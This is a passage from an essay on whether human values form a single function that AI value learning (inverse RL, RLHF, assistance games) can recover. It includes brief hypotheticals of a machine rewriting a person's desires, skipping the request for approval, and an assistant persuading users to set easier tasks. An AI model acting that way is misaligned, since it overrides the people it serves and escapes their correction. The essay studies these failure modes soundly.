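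It isn't clear that people in these markets are discovering what they want. In 2003, Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden found that when people bid repeatedly, their bids moved towards the previous market price, even though they couldn't learn from that price how much they would like a bet. Jacinto Braga, Steven Humphrey and Starmer reported in 2009 that market experience made the usual reversal less common but the opposite one more common, which is hard to explain if experience only removes mistakes.

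Random mistakes also explain the original experiments poorly. They could make answers inconsistent, but they wouldn't make choices depend on the possible losses while prices depended on the prizes. Plott's view is most convincing for things that people can try repeatedly, such as foods or jobs. If Anna tastes enough wines, she may well find out which she likes. But she can't practise choosing between whole futures, and nobody has yet lived among copied minds.

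### The search for a rational agent inside

Some economists who give policy advice deal with inconsistent choices by working out what a person would have chosen without psychological errors and treating that as the person's real preference. Critics of this approach call it preference purification.

It is sometimes easy to tell that a choice does not reflect a preference. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes a test in which a child points at one of two trays of treats and receives the treats on the *other* tray. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats and get two, although they understand the rule. It would be wrong to conclude that they prefer fewer treats.

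Mistakes are harder to identify in preferences about bets. Suppose Anna values money in proportion to the amount and would pay $12 for a 10% chance of $80. A purifier might say that she treats the 10% chance as if it were 15%, since 15% of $80 is $12. Correcting that mistake would lower her price to $8. But perhaps Anna enjoys hoping for a large prize and thinks this is worth an extra $4. Then she hasn't made a mistake, and the correction removes something she cares about.

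Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Sugden criticised the whole approach in 2016. They argue that it pictures a person as a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a faulty psychological shell that distorts how those preferences are expressed. They say that nothing in psychology corresponds to this agent, and that nobody has explained what mental process would give it preferences that don't depend on context.

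Their example is Joe, who takes cake in a cafeteria if the cake is displayed prominently and fruit if the fruit is. They imagine someone with Joe's feelings but unlimited attention, memory and reasoning ability. This person might still find cake more tempting when it is prominent. That wouldn't be an error of logic or fact, so better reasoning alone doesn't tell us whether Joe "really" prefers fruit.

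Daniel Hausman replied that purification doesn't require an inner rational agent. We can ask what Joe would prefer if he weren't making mistakes, just as we can ask how fast a car would go with its handbrake off. He is right that the question makes sense without such an agent. But we already know what a car is like with its handbrake off, whereas we first have to decide which influences on Joe interfere with his preferences. Idealised reflection raised the same difficulty, because we had to choose what to idealise.

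### Ranking only what people never reverse

In 2009, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to rank options without determining what Joe really wants. Their method ranks x above y only if Joe never chooses y when x is available. Suppose the cafeteria also has a stale sandwich, and we see what Joe picks from every menu under both displays.

| Available | Fruit prominent | Cake prominent |
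|---|---|---|
| Fruit and cake | Fruit | Cake |
| Fruit and sandwich | Fruit | Fruit |
| Cake and sandwich | Cake | Cake |
| All three | Fruit | Cake |

We can then go through the pairs:

1. Joe never takes the sandwich when there is fruit, so fruit ranks above the sandwich.
2. He never takes the sandwich when there is cake, so cake ranks above it too.
3. He sometimes takes cake when there is fruit, and sometimes takes fruit when there is cake, so neither ranks above the other.

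The method therefore gives an incomplete ranking, like the preferences in the previous section. It rules out pushing the sandwich on Joe but doesn't determine which of the other two the cafeteria should display.

This ranking can't be circular as long as we know what Joe picks from the full menu. Suppose fruit ranked above cake, cake above the sandwich, and the sandwich above fruit. Joe has to pick something when all three are available, but he can't pick cake because fruit is there, the sandwich because cake is there, or fruit because the sandwich is there.

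The method would also keep the useful part of the experiment with arbitrary prices. Suppose a person would pay anywhere from $16 to $56 for the keyboard, depending on the anchor, but always chooses it over the trackball. The keyboard then ranks above both the trackball and $10, and below $60, but has no ranking against $30.

The method's weakness is that a single odd choice can remove a ranking. If Joe is distracted one day and takes the sandwich from the full menu, the sandwich no longer ranks below anything. More data can make the ranking less complete, and a learner that observed Joe in thousands of situations might be left with very few rankings. The method also counts any mistake people make consistently as a preference. De Font-Reaulx's misinformed smoker might choose cigarettes whenever he can get them, and the method would then rank cigarettes above the alternatives.

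Bernheim and Rangel allow for this by leaving out choices that people made while misunderstanding their options. This seems sensible for the smoker, and for Joe if he mistook the sandwich for a fresh one. But somebody must decide which choices to leave out, so the method still involves a little purification. It involves less than the search for an inner agent does, because misunderstanding the options is a clearer error than finding cake tempting.

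### Whether human values exist

Alexey Turchin, who writes about AI safety, goes further than Slovic and argues that "human values" are useful descriptions of behaviour, not real things that an AI could learn. He compares people's values to a mountain with several peaks, which can count as one mountain, two or three, depending on how closely we look.

Part of Turchin's evidence is that situations often predict behaviour better than values do. In a 1973 experiment by John Darley and Daniel Batson, theology students on their way to give a talk passed a man slumped in a doorway. Of those with plenty of time, 63% helped, compared with 10% of those who were late. This shows that we can't predict much from knowing that someone values kindness. But the late students may still have valued it, because they may have cared both about the man and about not keeping their audience waiting. Turchin himself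 describes someone whose desires to eat a cake and to diet cancel out, so that they don't affect what the person does, and this example assumes that both desires exist.

He also says that values could exist only if we could find a brain region that contained them as explicit rules. That standard is too strict, because English speakers follow rules of grammar that nobody expects to find written in one place in the brain. Turchin points out that a neural network can acquire a tendency from training even though no single neuron stores it. The tendency is still real, and a person's values could be spread out in a similar way.

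A commenter objected that almost everyone shares many simple preferences, such as not wanting to be injured or to have a loved one die. Turchin replied that making a full and safe list of them would be difficult. That is probably true, but it concerns how much our values cover rather than whether we have any. His more convincing point is that a rough description of people's preferences may work well in ordinary life and fail elsewhere. He says that predicting 80% of people's choices is enough to sell T-shirts, but not enough for an AI to work out whether people should upload their minds to computers.

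Sotala suggests that values might be concepts we have come to associate with reward, so that thinking of them feels good or bad. The feeling reflects the brain's estimate of future reward. Someone who was attacked on a street may come to feel fear at the thought of walking there, because the bad feeling has spread from the attack to the place.

These feelings depend on context. Rats normally dislike a very salty taste, but they like and want it when their bodies are short of salt. A person walking home alone at night may dislike a route they usually enjoy. This is one reason a value learner shouldn't expect the same answer in every situation. Sotala accepts that there is no theoretical reason for a person's values to give consistent rankings.

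Sotala suggests that a learner could map what a person finds rewarding and how they feel about different concepts, then predict how they would settle conflicts between these. If the person could settle a conflict in several ways, the AI might nudge them towards the values that are easiest to satisfy, provided that they approved, judging by their present values. This resembles Yudkowsky's example of an AI that made its programmer want iron atoms. Requiring approval helps, but Sotala's own theory implies that whether the person approves may depend on the context in which the AI asks.

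Sotala's account is also unfinished. It gives more weight to what people like than to what they merely want, which he describes as a conjecture based on intuition. He says the framework doesn't yet make new testable predictions, so its main support so far is that it fits existing research.

### A function of the option and the context

The experiments rule out the simplest view, that each person has one function from options to values and reports it correctly whenever asked. A person's values could still be a function of both the option and the context. Anna could have one definite value for the long shot when choosing and a different one when setting a price.

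Some of what lies behind these answers may even stay the same. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) compared how people price bets with how they rate a bet's attractiveness. Under certain conditions, they could explain both kinds of answer by giving each bet one score for its chance of winning and one for its prize. People seemed to add the two scores when rating attractiveness and to multiply them when setting a price. With invented scores, we can see how this produces a reversal:

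| Bet | Score for chance | Score for prize | Added (attractiveness) | Multiplied (price) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely bet | 9 | 2 | 11 | 18 |
| Long shot | 3 | 7 | 10 | 21 |

Adding the scores puts the likely bet first, while multiplying the same scores puts the long shot first. If Anna's mind works like this, Plott is right that something stable underlies her answers, and Slovic is right that she has no ranking of the two bets until a task supplies a method for combining the scores. A learner could discover all four scores and both methods and still not know which bet to get for her.

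If people's preferences change with context, a value learner would need a reason to favor one context over the others. Sometimes there is one. Petitmengin's interviews gave people a better grasp of their own choices, which is a reason to favor the preferences people express after such an interview. Alternatively, the learner could act only on rankings that hold in every context, as Bernheim and Rangel suggest.

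The experiments also don't show whether Anna would have a single ranking after ideal reflection, because nobody has tested people under such conditions. Lichtenstein and Slovic came a little closer than most in their third experiment, where they reminded people of their earlier answers and asked them to think again, but they never asked them to explain why their prices conflicted with their choices. Someone who noticed the conflict would probably want to remove it, and could do so either by lowering their price for the long shot or by choosing it next time.

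## Whether behaviour and feedback can single out a value function

Psychologists can find contradictions in people's preferences by asking them both to choose between options and to price them. A value learner may get only one kind of evidence, and it returns a function whatever that evidence is, so its output may not reveal either of two failures. Many functions may fit the data equally well, in which case the learner has picked one by a tie-breaking rule, or no function may fit, in which case it has returned the least bad one.

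### Many rewards for one walk home

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from a policy, which specifies what someone does in each situation. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed this problem in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to model how people and animals learn, and to give artificial agents a reward function to pursue. They also thought a reward function often describes behaviour much more briefly than a policy does.

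One policy usually fits many reward functions. Some differences between them are harmless, such as doubling every reward, but others matter. Suppose Anna can walk home from work along the main road or turn into a park, where the only path leads home. She always goes through the park.

| Action | Function 1 | Function 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Take the main road home | 2 | 2 |
| Take the turning | 0 | 5 |
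| Walk through the park | 3 | −2 |

Both functions give the park route a total of 3 and the main road 2, so we can't tell from Anna's walks which function is hers. Suppose the council closes the park and the turning leads straight home past a car park. Function 1 then ranks the main road higher, by 2 to 0, while function 2 ranks the turning higher, by 5 to 2.

Function 2 adds 5 when Anna heads into the park and takes it away again when she walks out. Researchers call this kind of change potential shaping:

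r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)]

Here s is the current situation, a is the action, s′ is the next situation, γ is the discount on future rewards, and E averages over what might happen next. Φ can assign any number to each situation. In the example, Φ is −5 for the park and 0 elsewhere, with no discounting.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the general result for noisily rational people, who are more likely to choose better options but don't always do so. However rich the data, their behaviour in one environment determines the reward function only up to shaping. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result beyond finite sets of situations and adds that behaviour doesn't determine the rewards for things the person never does.

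A learner can still return a single function by adding a tie-breaker. Ng and Russell's original method chose the reward function under which the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for all the reward functions that fit a policy and narrows them down with assumptions such as sparsity (most entries are zero). Such assumptions may be reasonable for a robot's task, but Anna's walks give no evidence for them.

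Some researchers aim only to predict behaviour. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) considers a follower who responds to a leader's strategy. When the follower's reward function cannot be learned exactly, the goal is to find one that leads to nearly the same responses. Even this can fail, because in some games no strategy available to the leader would reveal enough to make the remaining error arbitrarily small.

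Some of a person's values may never affect their choices. *The Pointers Problem* describes a perfectly rational person who cares about the happiness of strangers whom their actions will never affect. This person would behave the same way if they didn't care. Asking people about their values may not help much either. If a system asks people to rank possible worlds from pictures, they will rank worlds with pictures of mass graves low, and the system may learn that they want killings kept out of the news. The essay also asks what a system should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts. The problem there is that one of the value function's inputs doesn't exist, rather than that the system lacks evidence about the function.

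### The same cake for opposite reasons

Watching Anna in more environments can resolve the ordinary ambiguities. Her route after the park closed would distinguish the two functions, and Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed in 2016 that optimal behaviour across all possible environments would determine her value function except for its scale. But their result assumes she always acts optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) and find an ambiguity that further observation can't remove.

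A person's policy can be modelled as the result of a reward function and a planner. The planner maps what the person wants to what they do, including all their errors and biases. Suppose Anna eats cake every night.

| Planner | Reward function | Predicted behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: does whatever best serves her aims | She wants cake | Eats cake every night |
| Anti-rational: does whatever worst serves her aims | She wants to avoid cake | Eats cake every night |
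| Indifferent: follows habit whatever her aims are | Anything | Eats cake every night |

For any policy, the proof defines a planner that outputs that policy whatever the reward function is, so every reward function is consistent with the policy. Kripke's sceptic relied on sums that nobody had yet done, but this argument holds even when the learner already knows what Anna would do in every possible situation.

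Nobody thinks that Anna is anti-rational about everything. A more realistic possibility is that she wants to avoid cake and gives in every evening. A system that helps her has to know whether to buy more cake or stop buying it, and the record of her evenings is the same in both cases. The possible cost is large. If the learner can't rule out any reward function, a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues implies that whatever it does, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the worst possible. (Regret is the amount by which a result falls short of the best one available.)

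Knowing how an agent works doesn't always help. In an informal version of the argument, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong describes a simple agent that keeps pressing button 0. If an outsider presses button X, the agent switches to button 1, and if the outsider presses X again, it switches back. We know its complete program, but at least three accounts of its values fit:

- It values pressing button 0, and X overrides its values, as forced brain surgery might.
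- It values pressing button 1, and X frees it from a constraint, such as a tedious social obligation.
- It always does what it values, and X changes which button gives it pleasure.

### Why simplicity doesn't pick out the right pair

When many theories fit the data, scientists prefer the simpler ones. A learner could do the same with pairs of a planner and a reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it (its Kolmogorov complexity).

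Suppose that the pair we would all regard as correct takes a program of 1,000,000 binary digits. We can build some absurd pairs from it:

1. Run the correct planner on the correct reward function. This gives Anna's policy and takes only a few more digits.
2. Build the indifferent planner, which always outputs that policy, and add a reward function that is zero everywhere.
3. Alternatively, build a reward function that gives 1 to whatever Anna does and 0 to everything else, and add a planner that always takes the largest immediate reward.
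4. Alternatively, put a minus sign in front of both the correct reward function and the correct planner. Anna now wants the opposite of everything she really wants and is bad at getting it.

If each construction takes 200 digits, no absurd pair needs more than 1,000,200. The correct pair can't be much simpler than they are.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the correct pair is considerably more complex than the absurd ones. It has to specify which of Anna's actions are mistakes and how bad they are, and they argue that her policy doesn't contain this information. People from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently. In a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, people disagreed about which choice was rational in a famous puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If it takes another 50,000 digits to specify what counts as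 a mistake and how bad it is, a preference for simpler pairs will favour the absurd ones.

The conjecture matters more than the theorem. Under a standard simplicity prior, each extra digit halves a program's probability, so a correct pair that was even 200 digits shorter than its absurd rivals would be overwhelmingly more probable. The theorem allows a gap of that size and the conjecture rules it out, but Armstrong and Mindermann describe their arguments for the conjecture as mostly qualitative. The conjecture could be false if the shortest description of Anna's behaviour includes separate parts of her brain for representing what she wants and for working out how to get it. The pair with the minus signs is harder to dismiss, since it differs from the correct pair by only a few digits, and which of the two is shorter may depend on the programming language.

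Evidence from inside the brain might help identify a person's reward function. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a very strong poker hand, but her opponent Bob is playing as if his were even stronger. She calls his bet. She may want money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think, from his manner, that he has the better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation. If Alice were a computer program, we could look for the line that estimates her chance of winning and see whether she calls when this number is high or low. But we would have to know that a line labelled "chance of winning" really represents that, and nobody has labelled the parts of a human brain.

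Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions* about what counts as roughly rational behaviour and which reward functions are plausible. People must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. For example, if someone paid more for a keyboard after writing down a high social security number, most of us would call that a mistake and wouldn't infer that they like their spending to match the number.

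Assigning probabilities to all the candidate value functions isn't a safe substitute for singling one out. Suppose a system could operate on Anna's brain to make her want pebbles. It assigns 99% probability to the view that this would override her real values, and 1% to the view that whatever she wants after the operation is what counts. Leaving her alone is worth 100 on either view. Operating is worth 95 on the first view and 1,000 on the second, because pebbles are easy to supply. The expected value of operating is therefore 0.99 × 95 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 104.05, which is more than 100, so the system operates.

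### How accurate the planner has to be

Most identifiability results since 2017 are consistent with this. They show what behaviour reveals if we assume a particular planner. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the usual assumptions, such as optimal or noisily rational choice, are too simple to describe humans. They work out how far a person's behaviour can depart from each model before the inferred reward function is wrong.

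Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that a very mild error in the model of behaviour can lead to a very large error in the reward function. This might happen, for example, with a noisily rational model, in which the difference in reward between two options is the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing one over the other. If Anna chooses cake 99.9% of the time, the model puts cake 6.9 points ahead. If she chooses it 99.99% of the time, the lead is 9.2 points, which is a third higher. A slip of the hand about once in a thousand evenings would be enough to account for the difference.

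*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that psychology can make these models more accurate but realistically will never make them error-free. For a learner with an approximately correct planner, the question is then whether its mistakes affect any decision that matters. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a more encouraging result, a 2022 proof that if a learner sees behaviour in sufficiently different environments, what it learns will carry over to new ones, even if it hasn't fully identified the reward function. But the proof doesn't address the problem that Anna's planner is unknown.

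### Hidden functions and missing ones

None of these results shows that Anna has no value function. Suppose an engineer hard-codes a utility function into a robot, gives it a planner full of errors, and then loses the notes. People who only watched the robot would face the same ambiguities. Observers might also describe it as wanting different things depending on whether they studied its circuits, program or movements. Even so, "the utility function that the engineer put in" refers to exactly one function.

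The robot example shows that a value function can exist even when outsiders can't identify it. It doesn't show that Anna has one, because something the engineer did picks out the robot's function, and Anna had no engineer. If nothing about her brain or her judgements picks out a function for her, then "Anna's value function" may be more like "the fraction that approximates π". We could use 3, 22/7 or 355/113, depending on how we want to trade simplicity against precision, and none of them is uniquely correct.

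In *Learning values, or defining them?*, Armstrong advises us to stop assuming that there is a true reward function to find. He compares two questions. The first is whether a teapot is now floating between the orbits of Earth and Mars. We may never find out, but we think there is a definite answer. The second is who won the 1986 World Cup match between England and Argentina. Officially Argentina won, but Diego Maradona scored one of its goals with his hand. We already know all the relevant facts, so the answer depends only on what we mean by winning.

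Armstrong thinks that human values are usually more like the football match. Researchers say that people have a true reward function R and that a procedure P will find it, but they have defined only P. If P behaves oddly, someone who believes in R will try to make P converge better on R. Armstrong would have them ask instead whether P is a good definition of human values. He thinks this is the better question even if R exists, because no one has a satisfactory definition of R and it is hard to converge on something undefined.

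This is good practical advice, and Armstrong says it helped him find faults in value-learning algorithms. But the planner result doesn't by itself support his comparison with the match, since behaviour would be just as ambiguous if R existed but was hidden, like the teapot. We also need a standard for judging definitions, and the match suggests that this standard could be partial. People can disagree about whether Argentina really won, but no reasonable definition makes France the winner, because France wasn't playing. Similarly, every reasonable definition of Anna's values might imply that she doesn't want to lose a leg, while leaving open what she thinks of copied minds.

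### Learning from comparisons

Developers of language models usually show someone two answers and ask which is better, instead of observing people's behaviour. They fit a reward model to many such comparisons, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert notes in *The Nature of Preferences* that the literature on it rarely mentions inverse reinforcement learning, although the two are closely related.

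The standard way to fit the reward model is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a reward r and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A and B have the same reward, people choose A half the time. If A's reward is one point higher, they choose it 73% of the time, and if it is two points higher, 88%. Training finds the rewards that make the observed choices most probable.

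Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, argues that an even split can mean two very different things. The answers may be equally good, or one may contain a serious error that few people notice. Xing represents this by writing the logarithm of the odds of choosing A over B as

η + β × (value of A − value of B)

where β is how much attention people pay to the difference and η is a default, such as a liking for long or confident answers. Suppose that people choose A nine times out of ten, so that the logarithm is 2.2. The Bradley–Terry model concludes that A is 2.2 points better. But the data fit equally well if β is 1, A is one point *worse*, and its confident tone adds 3.2. Xing proves that any values at all fit any set of percentages if the defaults are free to vary. The default and the attention together play the part of Armstrong and Mindermann's planner.

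Response times might help distinguish a near tie from a difference that people overlooked. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. Their choices carried almost no information about how much closer one bar was, but their response times carried some. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. However, Xing could interpret the times because the experimenters had set the angles and knew the right answers, whereas researchers studying values have no known right answers to use.

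### Three raters without a ranking

In the cases so far, at least one function has fitted the data. Now suppose that three raters rank three answers as ABC, BCA and CAB. Each rater has a complete ranking, but the majority preferences form a cycle, as they did with the three orders of moral arguments: two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No Bradley–Terry reward can represent this, because r_A would have to be greater than r_B, r_B greater than r_C, and r_C greater than r_A (*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, 2026).

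Training still produces a reward function. It minimises a loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. The table shows the loss, in nats, for three sets of predictions.

| Predictions | A against B | B against C | C against A | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rewards | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| A's reward raised by 0.5 | 0.641 | 0.693 | 0.807 | 0.714 |
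| The true two-thirds for each pair | 0.637 | 0.637 | 0.637 | 0.637 |

Raising A's reward improves the prediction for A against B but worsens the one for C against A by more. The same is true of B and C, so the best fit gives all three answers the same reward. Its loss is 0.693, while a model that could represent the cycle would achieve 0.637. Three indifferent raters who tossed coins would produce the same rewards, so we can't tell from the reward function which kind of group we have.

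We can detect the problem from the comparisons. Xing's test is to add up the logarithms of the odds for each pair around each cycle. A Bradley–Terry reward function fits exactly if every sum is zero. Here the odds for each pair are 2 to 1, so the sum is 3 × ln 2, or about 2.08. Xing also derives an estimate of how much accuracy the best reward function loses. In this case the estimate is 0.060 nats, and the actual loss is 0.057.

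A weaker test is whether a reward function could rank the answers in the order that majorities prefer. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that one can if and only if there is no majority cycle. Under mild assumptions, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. This is less serious than it sounds, because a single cycle among thousands of answers is enough to rule out such a function, and that cycle might involve only bad answers.

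Real data suggest a small misfit. Xing analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. After removing ties and rarely compared pairs, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. About 4.2% of the variation was cyclic, so no reward function could represent it. If the Bradley–Terry model were true, chance would produce 2.5% on average and more than 3.5% only one time in twenty. But the best reward function lost only 0.0034 bits per comparison, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. The evidence for cycles was also weaker when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. The votes mix many people and questions, so they don't show that any individual has cyclic preferences.

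### Becoming certain of something false

A Bayesian learner like Dewey's has a similar problem if none of the utility functions it considers is true. It can't conclude that they are all false. As the data accumulate, it shifts its probability to whichever hypothesis predicts the data best, however poor that hypothesis is.

Suppose that Anna now eats cake on 60 nights out of 100, depending on what kind of day she has had. A learner considers only two hypotheses and starts by giving them equal probability. On the first, she loves cake and eats it on 90% of nights. On the second, she would rather avoid cake and eats it on 30%. The first hypothesis makes each of the 60 nights with cake three times as probable, but the second makes each of the 40 nights without it seven times as probable. The odds in favour of the second are

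7⁴⁰ / 3⁶⁰ ≈ 150,000 to 1

The learner is now practically certain that Anna would rather avoid cake, although she eats it on most nights. Another hundred nights like these would make it even more certain.

Suppose a learner assumes that the three raters, as a group, have one of the rankings ABC, BCA or CAB, and that they choose the higher-ranked answer two-thirds of the time. Each ranking is right about two pairs and wrong about the third, so all three fit equally well in the long run. But chance variation in the data pushes the odds one way or the other, and the swings grow as the data accumulate. After 900 comparisons, the odds between any two of the rankings will more often than not be over 10,000 to 1 in one direction. The learner will usually be confident in one ranking even though the group has no ranking, and with more data it may become equally confident in a different one.

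### What training returns for a mixed group

When raters disagree, the fitted rewards follow a voting rule that few developers choose deliberately. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan and colleagues show that ordinary preference learning ranks options by their Borda count when there is "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's comparisons but is missing from the data, such as who the rater was or what they had in mind. The Borda count gives an option a point each time a voter ranks it above another option.

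Suppose that three raters rank the answers ABC and two rank them BCA.

| Answer | Head-to-head results | Borda points |
|---|---|---|
| A | Beats B 3–2 and C 3–2 | 6 |
| B | Loses to A 2–3, beats C 5–0 | 7 |
| C | Loses to A 2–3 and to B 0–5 | 2 |

A majority prefers A to each of the others, but the Bradley–Terry model gives B the highest reward because the best fit matches each answer's total wins, and B has the most. If we remove C from the data, A beats B 3–2 and gets the higher reward. So the ranking of A and B depends on whether the data include comparisons with C.

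The same thing can happen without disagreement. In an example of Xing's, A is better than B and B is better than C, but the difference between B and C is much easier to see. Suppose people choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time. The majority is right about every pair. The best fit nevertheless ranks B above A, with rewards of about 1.11 for B, 0.98 for A and 0 for C, because people choose B over C so often.

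A Borda count also barely reflects how much people care. *Distributional Preference Learning* gives an example in which a minority of low-income students badly need an answer to include information about Pell Grants, a form of financial aid. Suppose leaving this out is worth 1 point to each of the 80% of students who don't need it, and including it is worth 10 points to each of the others. Including it has the higher average value, 2 against 0.8, but leaving it out wins 80% of the comparisons and so gets the higher reward.

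Later work has looked for ways to change the rule. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports a 2025 result by Xiao and colleagues that training does respect majorities if a single person labels each comparison. It also reports that Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) achieved this by weighting comparisons differently in the loss. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes a method that drops the single reward function and looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats by a majority. For the three raters whose preferences form a cycle, this mixture gives each answer a third of the time.

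*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that every method of learning from preferences contains a rule for making collective decisions, whether or not its designers intended one. However many times the five raters compared A, B and C, their answers would give us no evidence about whether to use majority rule, which puts A first, or the Borda count, which puts B first.

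## Aims that do not need one complete function

A designer who accepts having to choose a voting rule for the five raters can also stop looking for one complete function that belongs to a person. The best-known design in which a machine is uncertain about what people want still assumes that such a function exists.

### Assistance games

In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues described what researchers now call an assistance game, in which a person and a machine receive the same reward but only the person knows the reward function. The function contains a parameter θ, which for Anna might be the weight she puts on security. The machine assigns probabilities to the possible values of θ, updates them as it watches her, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

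The machine's uncertainty gives it a reason to let Anna stop it. Suppose it could enrol her on a course that has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to her and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Enrolling her immediately has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Suppose also that Anna knows what the course is worth to her and would refuse it if it were bad. If the machine proposes the course first, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

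An assistance game keeps all three of our demands. It has one true θ, and its reward function gives every outcome a value. The machine is wrong if it settles on another θ, which can happen if its model of the human's behaviour is wrong or if it never considered the true θ.

Being unsure which value function Anna has is different from her having no single function. Suppose the machine thinks that Anna's weight on security is equally likely to be ¼ or ¾. On average, the clerk with a raise then scores 8 and the clarinettist 7, so the machine steers her towards the clerk's job. It would also give up as much as one point to learn the true weight, since choosing the better career in each case would score 9 on average. If Anna has no ranking of the two careers, these scores don't measure anything about her, and the machine would be giving up points to learn a weight that doesn't exist.

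The machine may also stop asking. Suppose Anna has no settled view about the course and approves such proposals half the time at random. The machine treats this gap in her preferences as poor reporting of them, and it infers that her answers carry no information about θ. Asking is now worth only 1, half of the original 2, so the machine does better by enrolling her without asking.

### Choosing with a set of functions

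A system could instead learn that the weights range from ¼ to ¾ and treat the whole set as the answer. It would rule out an option only if another was at least as good under every weight and better under some, which leaves the undominated options. If Anna's gap is vagueness, the system would no longer have to find a single function. If her two careers are incomparable or on a par, it would no longer have to rank every pair of options.

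A set can still be wrong. If a learner inferred that Anna's weights ran only from 0.45 to 0.55, the clerk with a raise would score higher than the clarinettist under every weight in that range, by 7.7 to 7.3 at the closest. The learner would then attribute to Anna a preference she doesn't have.

The main difficulty is Broome's puzzle about choosing twice. Suppose Anna's assistant handles her job offers and accepts any swap that the set permits.

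| Current job (security, enjoyment) | Offer | Looking only at this pair | Remembering earlier jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk with a raise (11, 5) | Clarinettist (4, 10) | May accept | May accept |
| Clarinettist (4, 10) | Clerk (10, 4) | May accept | Must refuse |

Together, the two permitted swaps leave Anna one point lower on each scale, and someone could exploit this. She would pay a little to get the raise back, since having it is better under every weighting, and the exploiter could then offer her the same two swaps again.

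Johan Gustafsson used sequences like this one, called money pumps, to argue that rational preferences must be complete. But *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports that Elliott Thornley showed the argument fails against an agent that never accepts an offer it likes less than something it has already turned down. Sami Petersen later turned this into a formal rule for choosing over time. In the table, the rule blocks the second swap because the clerk's job is worse than the clerk's job with a raise, which Anna gave up earlier.

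The rule makes choices depend on the past. Someone who has only ever been a clarinettist may take the clerk's job, while Anna, with the same preferences and the same offer, may not. Gustafsson's argument relies on the principle that only the options still ahead can matter, which rules this out. But people often reason as Anna's assistant does, and would feel foolish taking a job worse than the one they had just left. A more practical problem is that a system serving her for decades would need a long record, and an entry might reflect tastes she no longer has.

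We also have to decide which options count as acceptable. Suppose Anna could become a librarian, which scores 6.5 for both security and enjoyment. Neither of the other two careers dominates this one, because clerk scores only 5.5 when w = ¼ and clarinettist scores only 5.5 when w = ¾. But under every weight, at least one of them scores 7 or more, so librarian is never the best choice. The philosopher Isaac Levi's stricter rule would exclude it. London and Mohseni (2025) report in *Learning the Value of Value Learning* that, under Levi's rule, people consider every weighted combination of their values, keep the options that are best under at least one, and use further values to choose among those.

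Leaving some outcomes unranked might even make a system safer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe an assistant whose reward depends on the task its user has set. If the assistant adds up its rewards across tasks, it can gain by persuading people to set easier ones. They suggest it should rank two histories only if both contain the same tasks, starting at the same times. It would then try to do each task well but have no preference about which task came next. They add that it is unclear how to engineer such preferences at scale.

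### Building a function from partial preferences

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued that a person's values can't be separated from their mistakes by observing behaviour. Armstrong has proposed a form of value learning that doesn't depend on there being a true function to find. A system would collect what he calls partial preferences, which are comparisons a person makes in their own head between a few situations, such as thinking that a day with more friends would be nicer if everything else stayed the same. The system would put these comparisons on a common scale, weight them, take account of the person's views about their own preferences, and combine everything into one utility function.

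We can return to Anna's Saturdays to see how much of the result someone has to decide. Suppose the two rules from the first example are now partial preferences, one for company and one for fresh air, and company gets 70% of the weight.

| Saturday | Company | Fresh air | Weighted total | Total after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill walk with two friends | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 0.77 |
| Dinner indoors with three friends | 6 | 0 | 4.2 | 0.70 |

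The last column shows the results after each preference is rescaled to run from 0 for Anna's worst Saturday to 1 for her best. Rescaling changes the top choice from dinner to the walk, though both procedures are consistent with everything Anna thought about company and fresh air.

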